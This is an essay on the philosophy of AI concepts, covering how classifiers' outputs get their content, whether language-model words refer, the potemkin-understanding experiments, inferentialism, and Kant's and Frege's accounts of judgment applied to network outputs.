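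Their longer example concerns how training penalises errors. SmartCredit outputs a probability that a borrower is high risk. The Brier score squares the gap between each probability and the truth, while the log-loss score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose a borrower is high risk and the network lowers its probability for "high risk" from 0.01 to 0.001. The Brier penalty, summed over both categories, rises from 1.960 to 1.996, or by less than 2 per cent. The log-loss penalty, in base 10, rises from 2 to 3, or by 50 per cent.

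Cappelen and Dever then define two versions of anchoring, one using the Brier score and the other log-loss. In both, people have labelled the training cases for some property, and the output stands for the simplest property that scores reliably low when compared with those labels. Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit makes very confident errors about people who speculate in bitcoin. Its output might then stand for "high risk" on the Brier version and for "bitcoin speculator, or high-risk person who isn't one" on the log-loss version.

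Some arithmetic shows how the versions could differ. Suppose that ten borrowers in 1,000 are speculators who repaid, and that the network gave each a 0.999999 probability of being high risk. If the output means "high risk", these errors add 0.02 to the average Brier penalty, which is the most that ten cases in 1,000 can add. They add 0.06 to the average log-loss penalty, and would add more if the probabilities were even closer to 1. If the output has the longer meaning, the ten outputs are almost perfect and add practically nothing to either penalty. The example works only when the network rates speculators who repaid as high risk. Rating a risky speculator as safe would be an error on either meaning.

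Which meaning gives the interpreter more knowledge depends on the circumstances. If many borrowers speculate in bitcoin, more of the outputs about them are true when read as "speculator or high risk". If few do, "high risk" is more informative, and anyone who knows that a borrower is high risk can infer the longer claim anyway. The bank's plans also matter. If it never lends to speculators, it needs SmartCredit only for non-speculators like Lucie. Cappelen and Dever argue that "high risk" is a good reason to refuse her, whereas "speculator or high risk" isn't. This last step is doubtful, because a bank that already knows Lucie isn't a speculator can conclude from the longer claim that she is high risk.

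A more serious worry is that the longer meaning brings back the disjunction problem by turning the network's most confident mistakes about safe speculators into correct outputs. The principle allows this, because an interpreter may gain knowledge from a reading that makes errors disappear. It also allows the outputs of identical copies of SmartCredit to mean different things at two banks, and to change meaning when a bank changes its lending policy. This is acceptable as advice on how a bank should read a score, but it is much harder to believe as an account of which concept the network has, since the network stays the same throughout.

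Changes to the network itself can also make it unclear what its output stands for. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It may have become better than its trainers at finding cancer, found a medically more useful category, or drifted to some uninteresting mixture of blood measurements. Deciding whether its output still means "cancer" requires a theory of which changes preserve reference. Cappelen and Dever think it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, and that future speakers will settle them by how they decide to use these systems.

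### Words in language models

Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, but the people who wrote it were already using words to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that this could be enough for a model's words to refer as well. *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) sets out their argument with an example before criticising it. A man called Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence. It is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. He still refers to Peano, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano himself. If a speaker can refer with so little knowledge and no direct contact, a model's lack of experience doesn't by itself prevent its words from referring.

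On this view, when a model that accepts images prints "There is a stop sign ahead", the words "stop sign" refer to stop signs because English speakers use them that way. This holds whether the model responded to the sign or to a line on the road. The argument could therefore succeed for the printed words and still leave open what any activation inside the model is about.

Ostertag objects that a word's history alone can't fix its reference. English speakers have always used "water" around H2O, which explains why the word doesn't refer to some other liquid found only on a distant planet. But wherever there is H2O there is also oxygen, so the word's history connects it to both and can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Ostertag also considers whether ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who might reserve the word for pure samples, but chemists' use varies too. A chemist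 who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, while one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes means something stricter.

This is a strong objection to the claim that history alone makes human words refer. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a language model's words refer, because a model might be able to borrow the word "water" along with whatever makes it refer to H2O when people use it. Whether a model can do this depends on what borrowing requires. Both Ostertag and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) point to Kripke's condition that a speaker must intend to keep the reference of the word she picks up. Mandelkern and Linzen are cautiously optimistic that models could have such intentions, but treat the question as open. Ostertag notes that others deny that speakers need any attitude of deference.

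Referring to Peano seems to require more than standing at the end of a chain that leads back to him. A parrot that learned the sentence about him would also stand at the end of such a chain, yet few people would say that it had referred to anyone. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, looks for a further condition that is weaker than having intentions. He argues that philosophers have applied the wrong theories because they have asked whether models have contentful mental states, when they should have asked whether models use words meaningfully. Linguistic meaning, unlike the content of thought, can depend on a language that already exists. The British philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished people who keep a name attached to its bearer by dealing with that person from people who merely pick the name up. In Grindrod's view, a language model can use names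 meaningfully, as people who pick them up do, but can't help to keep them attached to their bearers.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on a model's internal states. A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then adjusts it to fit the surrounding words. As Grindrod explains, older systems gave "bank" the same vector whether the text was about rivers or money, whereas current models give it different ones. These vectors come entirely from patterns in text, so it is unclear what could make one be about an actual riverbank.

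According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat referential grounding, a state's connection to the thing it stands for, as the central one. They argue that some models trained only on text have referential grounding through causal and historical relations to the world. They give an important role to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour answers like those rated highly, but they think some models can achieve grounding in limited areas without this training.

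Teleosemantics suggests why feedback could change what a model's state represents. Predicting the next token gives a state the function of tracking text. If raters prefer true answers, the state may also acquire the function of tracking what the text is about. But raters who reward answers that merely sound right would give it a different function. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded models understand language or have mental states. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would allow a state to be correct or incorrect about the world. A theory of content has to explain this whether or not the model understands anything.

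### Whose content it is

These proposals all rely on people somewhere, so a sceptic may say that the content belongs to the people and the machine only passes it on. Cappelen and Dever give this view to a character called Alfred. When SkinVision, a program that assesses photographs of moles, prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", Alfred says it is really the doctor who is telling the patient about the mole. When pressed, he says the programmer is telling the patient, just as a programmer greets the world through a program that prints "Hello World".

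His opponent replies with a variant of the giraffe example, in which a perverse programmer makes SkinVision print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" in place of the warning. Alfred says this wouldn't turn it into legal software, because its training made it a medical detector. His answer shows that the intention behind the printed words doesn't decide which concept the output stands for, though the intentions of the people who labelled the training photographs still may.

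Content that comes from other people may still be the system's own. A child learns the name "Feynman" from others, and her thoughts about him are still hers. The child may differ from the system in having beliefs and aims that involve the name. Grindrod reports that Lederman and Mahowald reserve the term "basic meaning" for words produced by agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. By that standard, the stop-sign detector's light has at most derived meaning, like a symbol on a map. Derived meaning is enough to make a blink correct or incorrect, but it only weakly supports the claim that the detector has a concept. Grindrod wants to show that language models could use words meaningfully in their own right even without such mental states. Unlike the light, language models at least produce sentences in a shared language.

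A different objection is that the content may have nothing to do with why the system produced its output. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as an activation, from its content, the thing in the world that it represents. In the earlier example, a white line accompanies every stop sign in the photographs and appears nowhere else. Suppose one labeller marks the photographs with stop signs as 1 and another marks those with white lines as 1. Their labels are identical, so training from the same weights in the same way will produce two identical networks. On the version of anchoring that follows the labeller's intention, one network's output means "stop sign" and the other's means "white line", even though both networks will respond to every future photograph in the same way.

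Defenders of externalism can accept this. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery work equally well in a ticket machine, but only the genuine one is legal money. Dretske also replied that content can help explain how a system came to be wired as it is, even if it doesn't set off any particular response. In the example, stop signs led one labeller to write 1, white lines led the other to do so, and each set of labels shaped the weights of the network trained on it.

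This reply explains how each network got its weights, but not why its light blinked at one photograph and not another. The pixels and weights explain that, and the explanation is the same for both networks. The forum post describes content as whatever an organism selectively tracks and uses to produce its behaviour. That would avoid the problem, because the two networks would then have the same content. But if the network tracks the white line, its output means "white line" even when the labeller was marking stop signs, and a blink at a line with no sign beside it is correct.

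## Using a concept in inference as well as in sorting

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom uses the example of a parrot that has learned to say "red" whenever someone shows it something red. He argues that reliable sorting isn't enough for having a concept. A speaker who calls a ball red can infer that it is coloured and that it isn't green all over. If she learns that the ball is scarlet, she can conclude that it is red without looking. The parrot can't draw any conclusion from its call, and it makes the call only when it sees something red.

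Philosophers call this view inferentialism. It holds that having a concept means knowing what follows from applying it, what would justify applying it and what it rules out. Brandom took the idea from Wilfrid Sellars, who argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that nobody could have a single concept of an observable property without having many others. Greater accuracy wouldn't give the parrot the concept of red. Brandom points out that iron reliably rusts in wet surroundings, and nobody thinks that it classifies them as wet by doing so. The parrot's call might still stand for red things, for instance because its trainer intended it to, so the call could meet the conditions set by a theory of content even though the parrot lacks the concept by inferentialist standards.

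A classifier with fixed labels is much like the parrot. Suppose its labels include both "dog" and "animal". A photograph that clearly shows a dog also clearly shows an animal, so both outputs should be close to 1. But softmax makes all the outputs add up to 1, so if both labels get the same high raw score, neither output can exceed 0.5. Raising the raw score for "dog" alone lowers the output for "animal", even though every dog is an animal.

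Engineers can avoid this by giving each label its own output between 0 and 1. If every training photograph labelled "dog" were also labelled "animal", the network would learn to produce the two labels together, but it would not infer "animal" from "dog". If someone showed it a car and set the "dog" output to 1 by hand, the "animal" output would stay low, because it depends on the image and not on the "dog" output.

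A language model trained only on text has nearly the opposite abilities. It can print that scarlet things are red and that red things are coloured, but it can't respond to a red ball. Sellars thought that a full grasp of a colour concept involved both abilities, though a person blind from birth can reason about red and seems to have at least part of the concept. Models that accept images can do both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts Descartes's belief that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli but could never arrange signs to suit endlessly varied circumstances. That description fits the classifier much better than it fits current language models. It is still an open question whether language models keep producing the right inferences when someone varies the task.

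### Recombining what one can think

The generality constraint comes from Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). In his version, anyone who can think that a sign is faded (*a* is F) and that a van is red (*b* is G) can also think that the sign is red (*a* is G). Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a faded number.

StopSignDetector fails this test because no part of it represents a particular sign separately from the property of being a stop sign. A more elaborate system might track objects through a video and label each one, so that it represented object 1 as a stop sign and object 2 as a van. It could also represent object 2 as a stop sign, but only if the pixels changed, so it couldn't consider that possibility while its input showed a van.

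In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) discusses less demanding accounts meant to cover animals as well as people. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. This suggests that it represents the other dogs separately from the properties they can have. Camp also requires that a thinker be able to represent things that aren't in front of it. Many animals can do this, since they can find their way to a distant place by a route they have never taken.

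A real parrot, Alex, could do much more than Brandom's imaginary one. When the psychologist Irene Pepperberg asked him whether two objects were the same or different in colour, shape or other respects, he could answer even if he had never seen the objects before. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels concluded that having one concept requires a "minimal semantic net". To have the concept of red, for example, a creature needs a contrasting colour concept, such as green, and two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as round and square. It must be able to combine red with round or square, but not with green.

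A classifier with one output for colour and another for shape would produce the right pattern of combinations, but it would still fail Pepperberg's test because it can't be asked how two objects are alike. By this standard, Alex plausibly had colour concepts, even though he couldn't have defended a claim about colour in an argument.

Language models recombine words easily, but so does a program that joins 100 names to 100 predicates and prints all 10,000 sentences. To show that a model can do more, we have to check whether it draws the right conclusions from new combinations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a well-known failure called the reversal curse, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A. For example, they can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent.

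Berglund and colleagues, who named the reversal curse, also found that models could reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt. The models could therefore handle both forms of the statement, and their difficulty was in retrieving a fact learned in training. Evans's generality constraint is about which thoughts someone can have, not which facts she can recall, so the reversal curse is not the clear violation it appears to be.

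### Functional concept proxies

Boge suggests that neural networks have functional concept proxies, because he thinks it is too generous to credit them with concepts but too dismissive to call them mere statistics. A proxy for something fills the same roles as that thing in one set of contexts but not in every other context. If Ann votes on a colleague's behalf at a meeting, for instance, she is the colleague's proxy there, but she doesn't do the colleague's other work. For concepts, the roles that matter are causal. Someone's concept of a dog leads her to call an animal a "dog" and to expect that it may respond to "sit". A functional concept proxy is anything that has the same effects as a concept in one set of tasks but not in all tasks.

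Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person, but only because its designers put it there. He finds deep neural networks special because they can develop proxies that nobody designed, perhaps including some for features that people have no concept of.

Boge recommends telling a proxy from a concept by changing the task slightly and looking for missing or meaningless connections. He discusses a network that generates pictures of rooms and landscapes, in which researchers found units that became active when it drew trees. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared, so the units did part of what the concept of a tree does for a person drawing one. But the network also produced pictures with stray vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, which the researchers removed by switching off other units. Boge argues that no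 person would learn that a violet smudge belongs with a bed, so the network had more plausibly learned correlations between pixels than the concept of a bed. He also cites adversarial examples in support.

The smudges are weaker evidence than he suggests. If switching off some units removed the smudges and left the beds, the fault may have been in the drawing rather than in how the network represented beds. Asking for a bed that is too short for the person standing next to it would be more informative, because this requires a connection between beds and lying down that a correlation between pixels might not supply.

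Boge's other reason is that concepts can grow. A biology student may begin with only a vague idea that epigenetics has something to do with genetics, then add more connections. He doubts that a network with a fixed structure, trained to minimise a single measure of error, can do this. He admits that brains have limits too and that systems combining several kinds of input might have a better claim to concepts. A current language model can use new information about epigenetics from its prompt, although this doesn't change its weights.

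The definition also leaves open which failures show that something is only a proxy for a concept. Most people fail at some tasks that use concepts they have. A beginner at chess who overlooks a checkmate, for example, still has more than a proxy for the concept of checkmate. To decide whether a failure is evidence of a proxy, we need some idea of the mistakes that people who have the concept make.

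### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to use human mistakes in this way, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They begin by explaining why exams work. A teacher can't ask a student about every possible haiku, but doesn't need to, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way.

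The formal account starts with the set X of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, so every member except *f*\* is a possible human misunderstanding. A keystone set is a smallest set of strings that separates *f*\* from all these misunderstandings. Anyone who classifies every string in a keystone set correctly therefore has the correct interpretation.

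Suppose, for illustration, that people interpret "haiku" in only the first three ways in this table.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 3-3-3 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | valid | invalid | invalid |
| "The pattern is 5-8-5" | invalid | valid | invalid |
| "Any three lines will do" | valid | valid | valid |
| A model's interpretation | valid | invalid | valid |

The 5-8-5 poem forms a keystone set by itself, since only a person with the correct interpretation rejects it. The model in the last row also rejects it but accepts the 3-3-3 poem, which no person in this example who rejects the 5-8-5 poem would do. Mancoridis and colleagues call this combination potemkin understanding, after the legendary villages made only of façades. They show that human exams are valid tests of language models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. It would be enough for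 every interpretation a model could have to be one that people could have too.

For the experiment, they assumed that a correct definition is a keystone. They chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, including the haiku, the Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined all 32 concepts, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct, which is 211 of 224. The models then faced three further tasks:

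- In classification, they decided whether something was an example of the concept.
- In generation, they produced an example that met extra conditions.
- In editing, they changed or completed a text so that it became an example, or stopped being one.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification, so that guessing would give a rate of 1, and reported an overall "potemkin rate" of 0.55. The table halves their figures to give the percentage of wrong answers about concepts the model had defined correctly.

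| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In the best-known example, GPT-4o explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". The word had to rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o supplied "soft". When the researchers asked whether "soft" rhymes with "out", GPT-4o seemed to recognise that it doesn't.

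To find out how common such conflicts are, they asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its output was an example. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in 32 per cent of cases, compared with about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The formal account represents a model's understanding as a single function from strings to 1 or 0, but there may be no such function for a model that offers a word as a rhyme and then classifies it as a non-rhyme.

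A third procedure started from questions in a standard benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. In one example, two people discover that one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model answered that they were third cousins, which is right because they share great-great-grandparents, but then graded this answer as wrong. Across the nine models, the grade differed from the expected one in 31 per cent of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But under the instructions, the grader could accept an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct, so some rejections may reflect strict marking rather than confusion about the concept.

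### People who define well and apply badly

The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the experiment had no human participants for comparison. It also halves all the published rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification figures, so the halved rates for generation and editing are wrong.

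Physics teachers have long known about this gap between reciting and applying. Eric Mazur wrote in *Peer Instruction* (1997) that students can recite Newton's third law, that two bodies push on each other equally hard. Yet many believe that a heavy truck pushes harder than a light car when they collide. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* makes the more general point that exams don't always reflect students' abilities.

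A correct definition is therefore weak evidence that a person understands a concept, and weaker evidence that a model does. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and simulated a stricter test. Of the concepts a model defined correctly, it went on to answer all ten further questions about their use correctly for 19 per cent. When it also had to get four classification questions right first, the figure rose to 40 per cent. If a model's errors were spread evenly at about 27.5 per cent, it would get all ten questions right only 4 per cent of the time (0.725^10 ≈ 0.04). The higher figures suggest that errors cluster, with a model having a fairly good grasp of some concepts and a poor grasp of others.

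Human failures don't fully account for the rhyme example. Mazur's students had a consistent false belief about trucks and cars, whereas GPT-4o gave an answer that contradicted both its own definition and its later verdict. People do make slips like this, but a person who knows that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out" would seldom offer it as a rhyme when asked for only one word. Without a human comparison, we can't say how much more often the models made such errors than people do.

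### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of a language, from her performance, which also depends on memory and attention. Someone who loses track of a long sentence may still know the grammar. Similarly, a model might have a concept but fail to use it because the task places other demands on it.

The generation tasks in the Potemkin experiment made many such demands. A model might have to write a payoff table for a game with nine outcomes, all the numbers different, in which exactly three outcomes were Pareto optimal (nobody could do better without someone else doing worse). For biases, it had to illustrate two while avoiding a third. GPT-4o gave one response per concept and failed 7 of 9 generation tasks in game theory (78 per cent), but only 3 of 12 on literary techniques (25 per cent) and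 2 of 11 on biases (18 per cent). It may have failed the game theory tasks because it was bad at arranging numbers under several constraints, not because it lacked the concepts. That explanation fits the classification errors less well, because those tasks required only a yes or no.

A language model's failure can credibly be blamed on an obstacle to performance, rather than on a missing concept, only if the model succeeds once somebody removes the obstacle without teaching it the concept. Without this condition, a defender could excuse every failure in the same way, and the claim that language models have concepts would be impossible to test.

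*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) comes close to such a test. It compares reasoning about family relations in familiar English words with the same reasoning in invented words that the prompt defines. Someone who grasped the defined relations perfectly should do equally well with both. All four models did better with the familiar words when they had to answer without visible working, but the gap often narrowed when they could reason first. Since extra reasoning adds no information about the relations, the narrowing suggests that the models could often draw inferences they missed when answering at once.

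*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can use facts about what other people know. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know a sealed packet contains mouldy food, but predict that she will complain about it instead of paying. The gap between recognising such facts and applying them was large on some tests and small on others, and in one case a model did better on the applied questions. Worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on one set of multi-step questions from 38.0 to 66.5 per cent for a Qwen model and from 40.9 to 61.5 per cent for a Llama model. These gains are weaker evidence of hidden competence, because the worked examples may have taught the models something.

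Some failures depend on features of the text unrelated to the concept. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. People would also find probable sentences easier, because they could guess, but someone who had mastered the code could decode either kind letter by letter. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though their accuracy still varies with the probability of the answer.

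### Tests on later models

The seven models in the main Potemkin experiment came out in 2024 and early 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment on the leading models of 2026. *PotARCin* (2026) adapts the experiment's tasks to ARC puzzles, in which a solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. These rules are the concepts in this version.

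*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests part of the problem by giving a familiar term a new meaning in the prompt and asking a question that depends on it. For instance, a prompt might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. On 1,244 such items, GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0 per cent. So the strongest of these models almost always applies a simple definition given in the prompt. The Potemkin experiment was harder in one respect, because its models had to take concepts they had learned in training and apply them to poems, games and people's accounts of their lives.

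Models can also apply a rule much better than they can discover it. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested how well 16 models that accept images learn a visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. All but the smallest applied a stated rule almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98. But ten of the models scored only 0.46 to 0.69 when they had to infer the rule, even when they worked from text descriptions and so did not have to interpret the images. A model can therefore follow a definition it is given without being able to infer that definition from examples, which is roughly the reverse of potemkin understanding.

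Knowing a definition can involve several skills. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that six models were good at spotting mistakes in definitions but often rejected correct definitions. The paper attributes this to a superficial grasp of how terms are connected. A general tendency to find fault would produce the same pattern and would also have raised the disagreement rate when Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to grade their own answers.

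### Having a concept to a degree

Given such uneven results, it is natural to say that a system can have a concept to a greater or lesser degree. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes this view, describing models' ability to use what they understand as "real but uneven".

*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) shows the unevenness in detail by grouping grid puzzles by the concept they require. The model Gemma4-31B solved 80 per cent of the puzzles about centres but 44 per cent of those about sameness and difference. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 80 and 18 per cent. A single score for "conceptual understanding" would hide these differences.

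The percentages don't measure what fraction of a concept a model has, though. A score of 44 per cent might mean that a model can use the concept of sameness in some kinds of puzzle and not others, or that it uses the concept unreliably in all of them. In the first case, but not the second, we would expect the model to lack some of the inferences that the concept supports. Puzzles also differ in how much they require besides the concept, so the concept with the lowest score may have scored lowest only because its grids were the hardest.

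Boge's proxies are easier to accommodate if having a concept is a matter of degree than if it has a sharp boundary. The wider the range of tasks in which a state functions as a concept would, the less reason there is to call it a proxy. For practical purposes, it may be enough to specify that range. A user learns more from "the model can use the concept of a Nash equilibrium to classify two-player games, but not to construct them" than from "the model has the concept", and the more specific description doesn't depend on where the boundary for having a concept is set.

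### How much inference is enough

Inferentialists still need to say which inferences matter to having a concept. If they all do, hardly any two people share one. A vet and a child draw different conclusions from "that is a dog", so they would have different concepts and couldn't disagree about dogs. The child would also lose her old concept whenever she learned something new about dogs. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this objection, known as the problem of holism, in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). It applies to language models too, since adjusting a model's weights slightly to teach it one fact about dogs would change its concept of a dog.

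To solve this by counting only the central inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal", we need a way to identify them. W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that there is no principled way to separate inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that rest on facts about the world. Central inferences are easier to identify for some concepts than for others. Shea cites evidence that children come to grasp division partly by understanding that repeatedly dividing a quantity makes it smaller but never reduces it to zero. There seems to be no equally clear sign that someone has grasped the concept of a dog.

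Shea avoids the problem by distinguishing a concept from a conception, which is the information a thinker uses in applying the concept and reasoning with it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient believes that arthritis can occur in muscles, although it is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The patient makes a bad inference, but he is still thinking about arthritis, which is why his doctor can correct him. The two have different conceptions but share a concept, because it refers to the same thing for both of them. Facts outside the patient help to determine what his concept refers to.

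On this view, a wrong inference about haikus wouldn't by itself show that a language model lacked the concept. But if reference were all that mattered, the trained parrot might have the concept of red after all. A plausible compromise is that facts outside the system determine which concept is in question, but the system counts as using it only if it draws enough correct inferences. The patient easily meets this requirement, because he knows that arthritis is a painful condition that doctors treat, but a classifier that only outputs "arthritis" for certain X-rays doesn't. Language models can draw many such inferences but have difficulty drawing them consistently.

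Brandom explains differently how people can share a concept. For him, what a speaker means depends on the inferences she ought to draw, not those she is disposed to draw. When the patient says that he has arthritis in his thigh, he commits himself to the claim that he has an inflamed joint there, whether he realises it or not, and the doctor can hold him to it. People with very different habits of inference can therefore share a concept because they are bound by the same standards. On this view, whether a language model can share the concept too depends on whether what it prints can commit it to anything.

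## What more a judgment requires

A person can wonder whether something is a stop sign, or suppose that it is, without judging that it is. Discussions of what a judgment adds usually start from Immanuel Kant and Gottlob Frege, and several writers have applied their ideas to machines.

### Kant and Frege

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Kant described concepts as predicates of possible judgments. For example, the concept of a body applies to metals among other things, so it can be the predicate of the judgment "Every metal is a body". He thought the understanding can use concepts only to make judgments. The generality constraint is a related modern view.

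Kant also distinguished judgments from associations. People who often lift things come to associate lifting with a feeling of pressure, and can report this by saying "When I carry a body, I feel a pressure of weight". Someone who judges that the body is heavy makes the stronger claim that it has weight no matter who lifts it or what they feel. A classifier trained to link certain patterns of pixels with the label "dog" might have only an association, without making any claim about the animal in the photograph.

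According to Kant, every judgment takes one of three forms under each of four headings.

| Heading | Forms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | universal, particular, singular | "All dogs bark", "Some dogs bark", "Rex barks" |
| Quality | affirmative, negative, infinite | "Rex is tame", "Rex is not tame", "Rex is non-tame" |
| Relation | categorical, hypothetical, disjunctive | "Rex is ill", "If Rex is ill, he sleeps", "Rex is either ill or tired" |
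| Modality | problematic, assertoric, apodictic | "Rex may be asleep", "Rex is asleep", "Rex must be asleep" |

"Rex barks" is therefore singular, affirmative, categorical and assertoric. An infinite judgment affirms a negative predicate. It places Rex in the unlimited class of things that aren't tame, whereas a negative judgment only denies that he is tame. Modality concerns whether the thinker takes a judgment's content to be possible, true or necessary, and Kant held that it adds nothing to that content.

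Frege, the founder of modern logic, separated content from commitment more sharply. In *Thoughts* (1918), he distinguished three acts: grasping a thought, judging (recognising that the thought is true), and asserting (making that judgment known). "Is Rex asleep?" and "Rex is asleep" express the same thought, and a person can understand the question without knowing the answer. An actor who says on stage that the house is on fire expresses a thought but doesn't assert it. Likewise, someone who says "If Rex is asleep, the house is quiet" doesn't assert that Rex is asleep.

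In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), Frege put a vertical stroke in front of a formula to show that the writer judges its content to be true. He treated most of Kant's distinctions between kinds of judgment as differences in what is judged, or merely in grammar. Judging that Rex isn't tame is the same act as judging that he is, but with a different content. Finding out what an AI system's output means is therefore different from finding out whether the system takes it to be true.

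### The possible meanings of 0 and "dog"

In *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective*, a revision of his earlier paper, Seo (2026) uses Kant's headings to argue that people can't tell which form of judgment a network's output has. He imagines a network that outputs 1 for images containing a human face and 0 for all others. Under the heading of quantity, an output of 1 might mean "This image has a human face", or it might be a claim about some or all images of the same type.

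Under the heading of quality, an output of 0 might express the negative judgment "This is not a face" or the infinite judgment "This is a non-face". Seo points out that the network can't be making only ordinary affirmative judgments, because it would have nothing to affirm when it outputs 0. He sometimes phrases the infinite judgment as "This image has a nonhuman face", but that would be true of a photograph of a monkey and false of a photograph of a chair, so "This is a non-face" fits the network's outputs better.

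The heading of relation raises a similar difficulty for a classifier with the labels "dog", "cat" and "car". Its output "dog" might be a simple claim that there is a dog. It might instead rest on a conditional, that if an image has certain features it contains a dog, and on the fact that this image has those features. Or it might be the answer by elimination described earlier, "neither cat nor car".

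Seo concludes that the forms of judgment overlap in a network's output, and he calls this "AI's uncertainty" by analogy with the uncertainty principle in physics. His examples don't support such a strong conclusion. If nobody can tell which form an output has, it may still have only one form, or none at all.

### What softmax leaves out

Seo's argument about modality concerns softmax, the last step in many classifiers. If the raw scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the output for label *i* is

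p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Suppose that a photograph gets the scores in the second column of this table.

| Label | Raw score z | e^z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| car | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 11.21 | 1.00 |

Adding the same constant *c* to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e^c, which cancels. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, and the outputs are still 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The outputs depend only on the differences between the scores, so they don't show whether all the scores were high or all were low.

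If someone shows the classifier a chair, the network might detect hardly any sign of a dog, a cat or a car and produce the scores −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9. It would then output 66 per cent for "dog". If the three scores were equal, each label would get a third, because the outputs always add up to 1. Unless engineers add a fourth label, the outputs cannot indicate "none of these".

Anyone who reads 0.66 as the probability that the photograph shows a dog would therefore be badly wrong about the chair. A safer reading is that if the photograph shows a dog, a cat or a car, the probability that it shows a dog is 0.66. The chair doesn't make this false, because it is none of the three. Even this reading needs evidence that the network is calibrated, meaning that of the photographs of dogs, cats and cars that get 0.66 for "dog", about 66 per cent show dogs.

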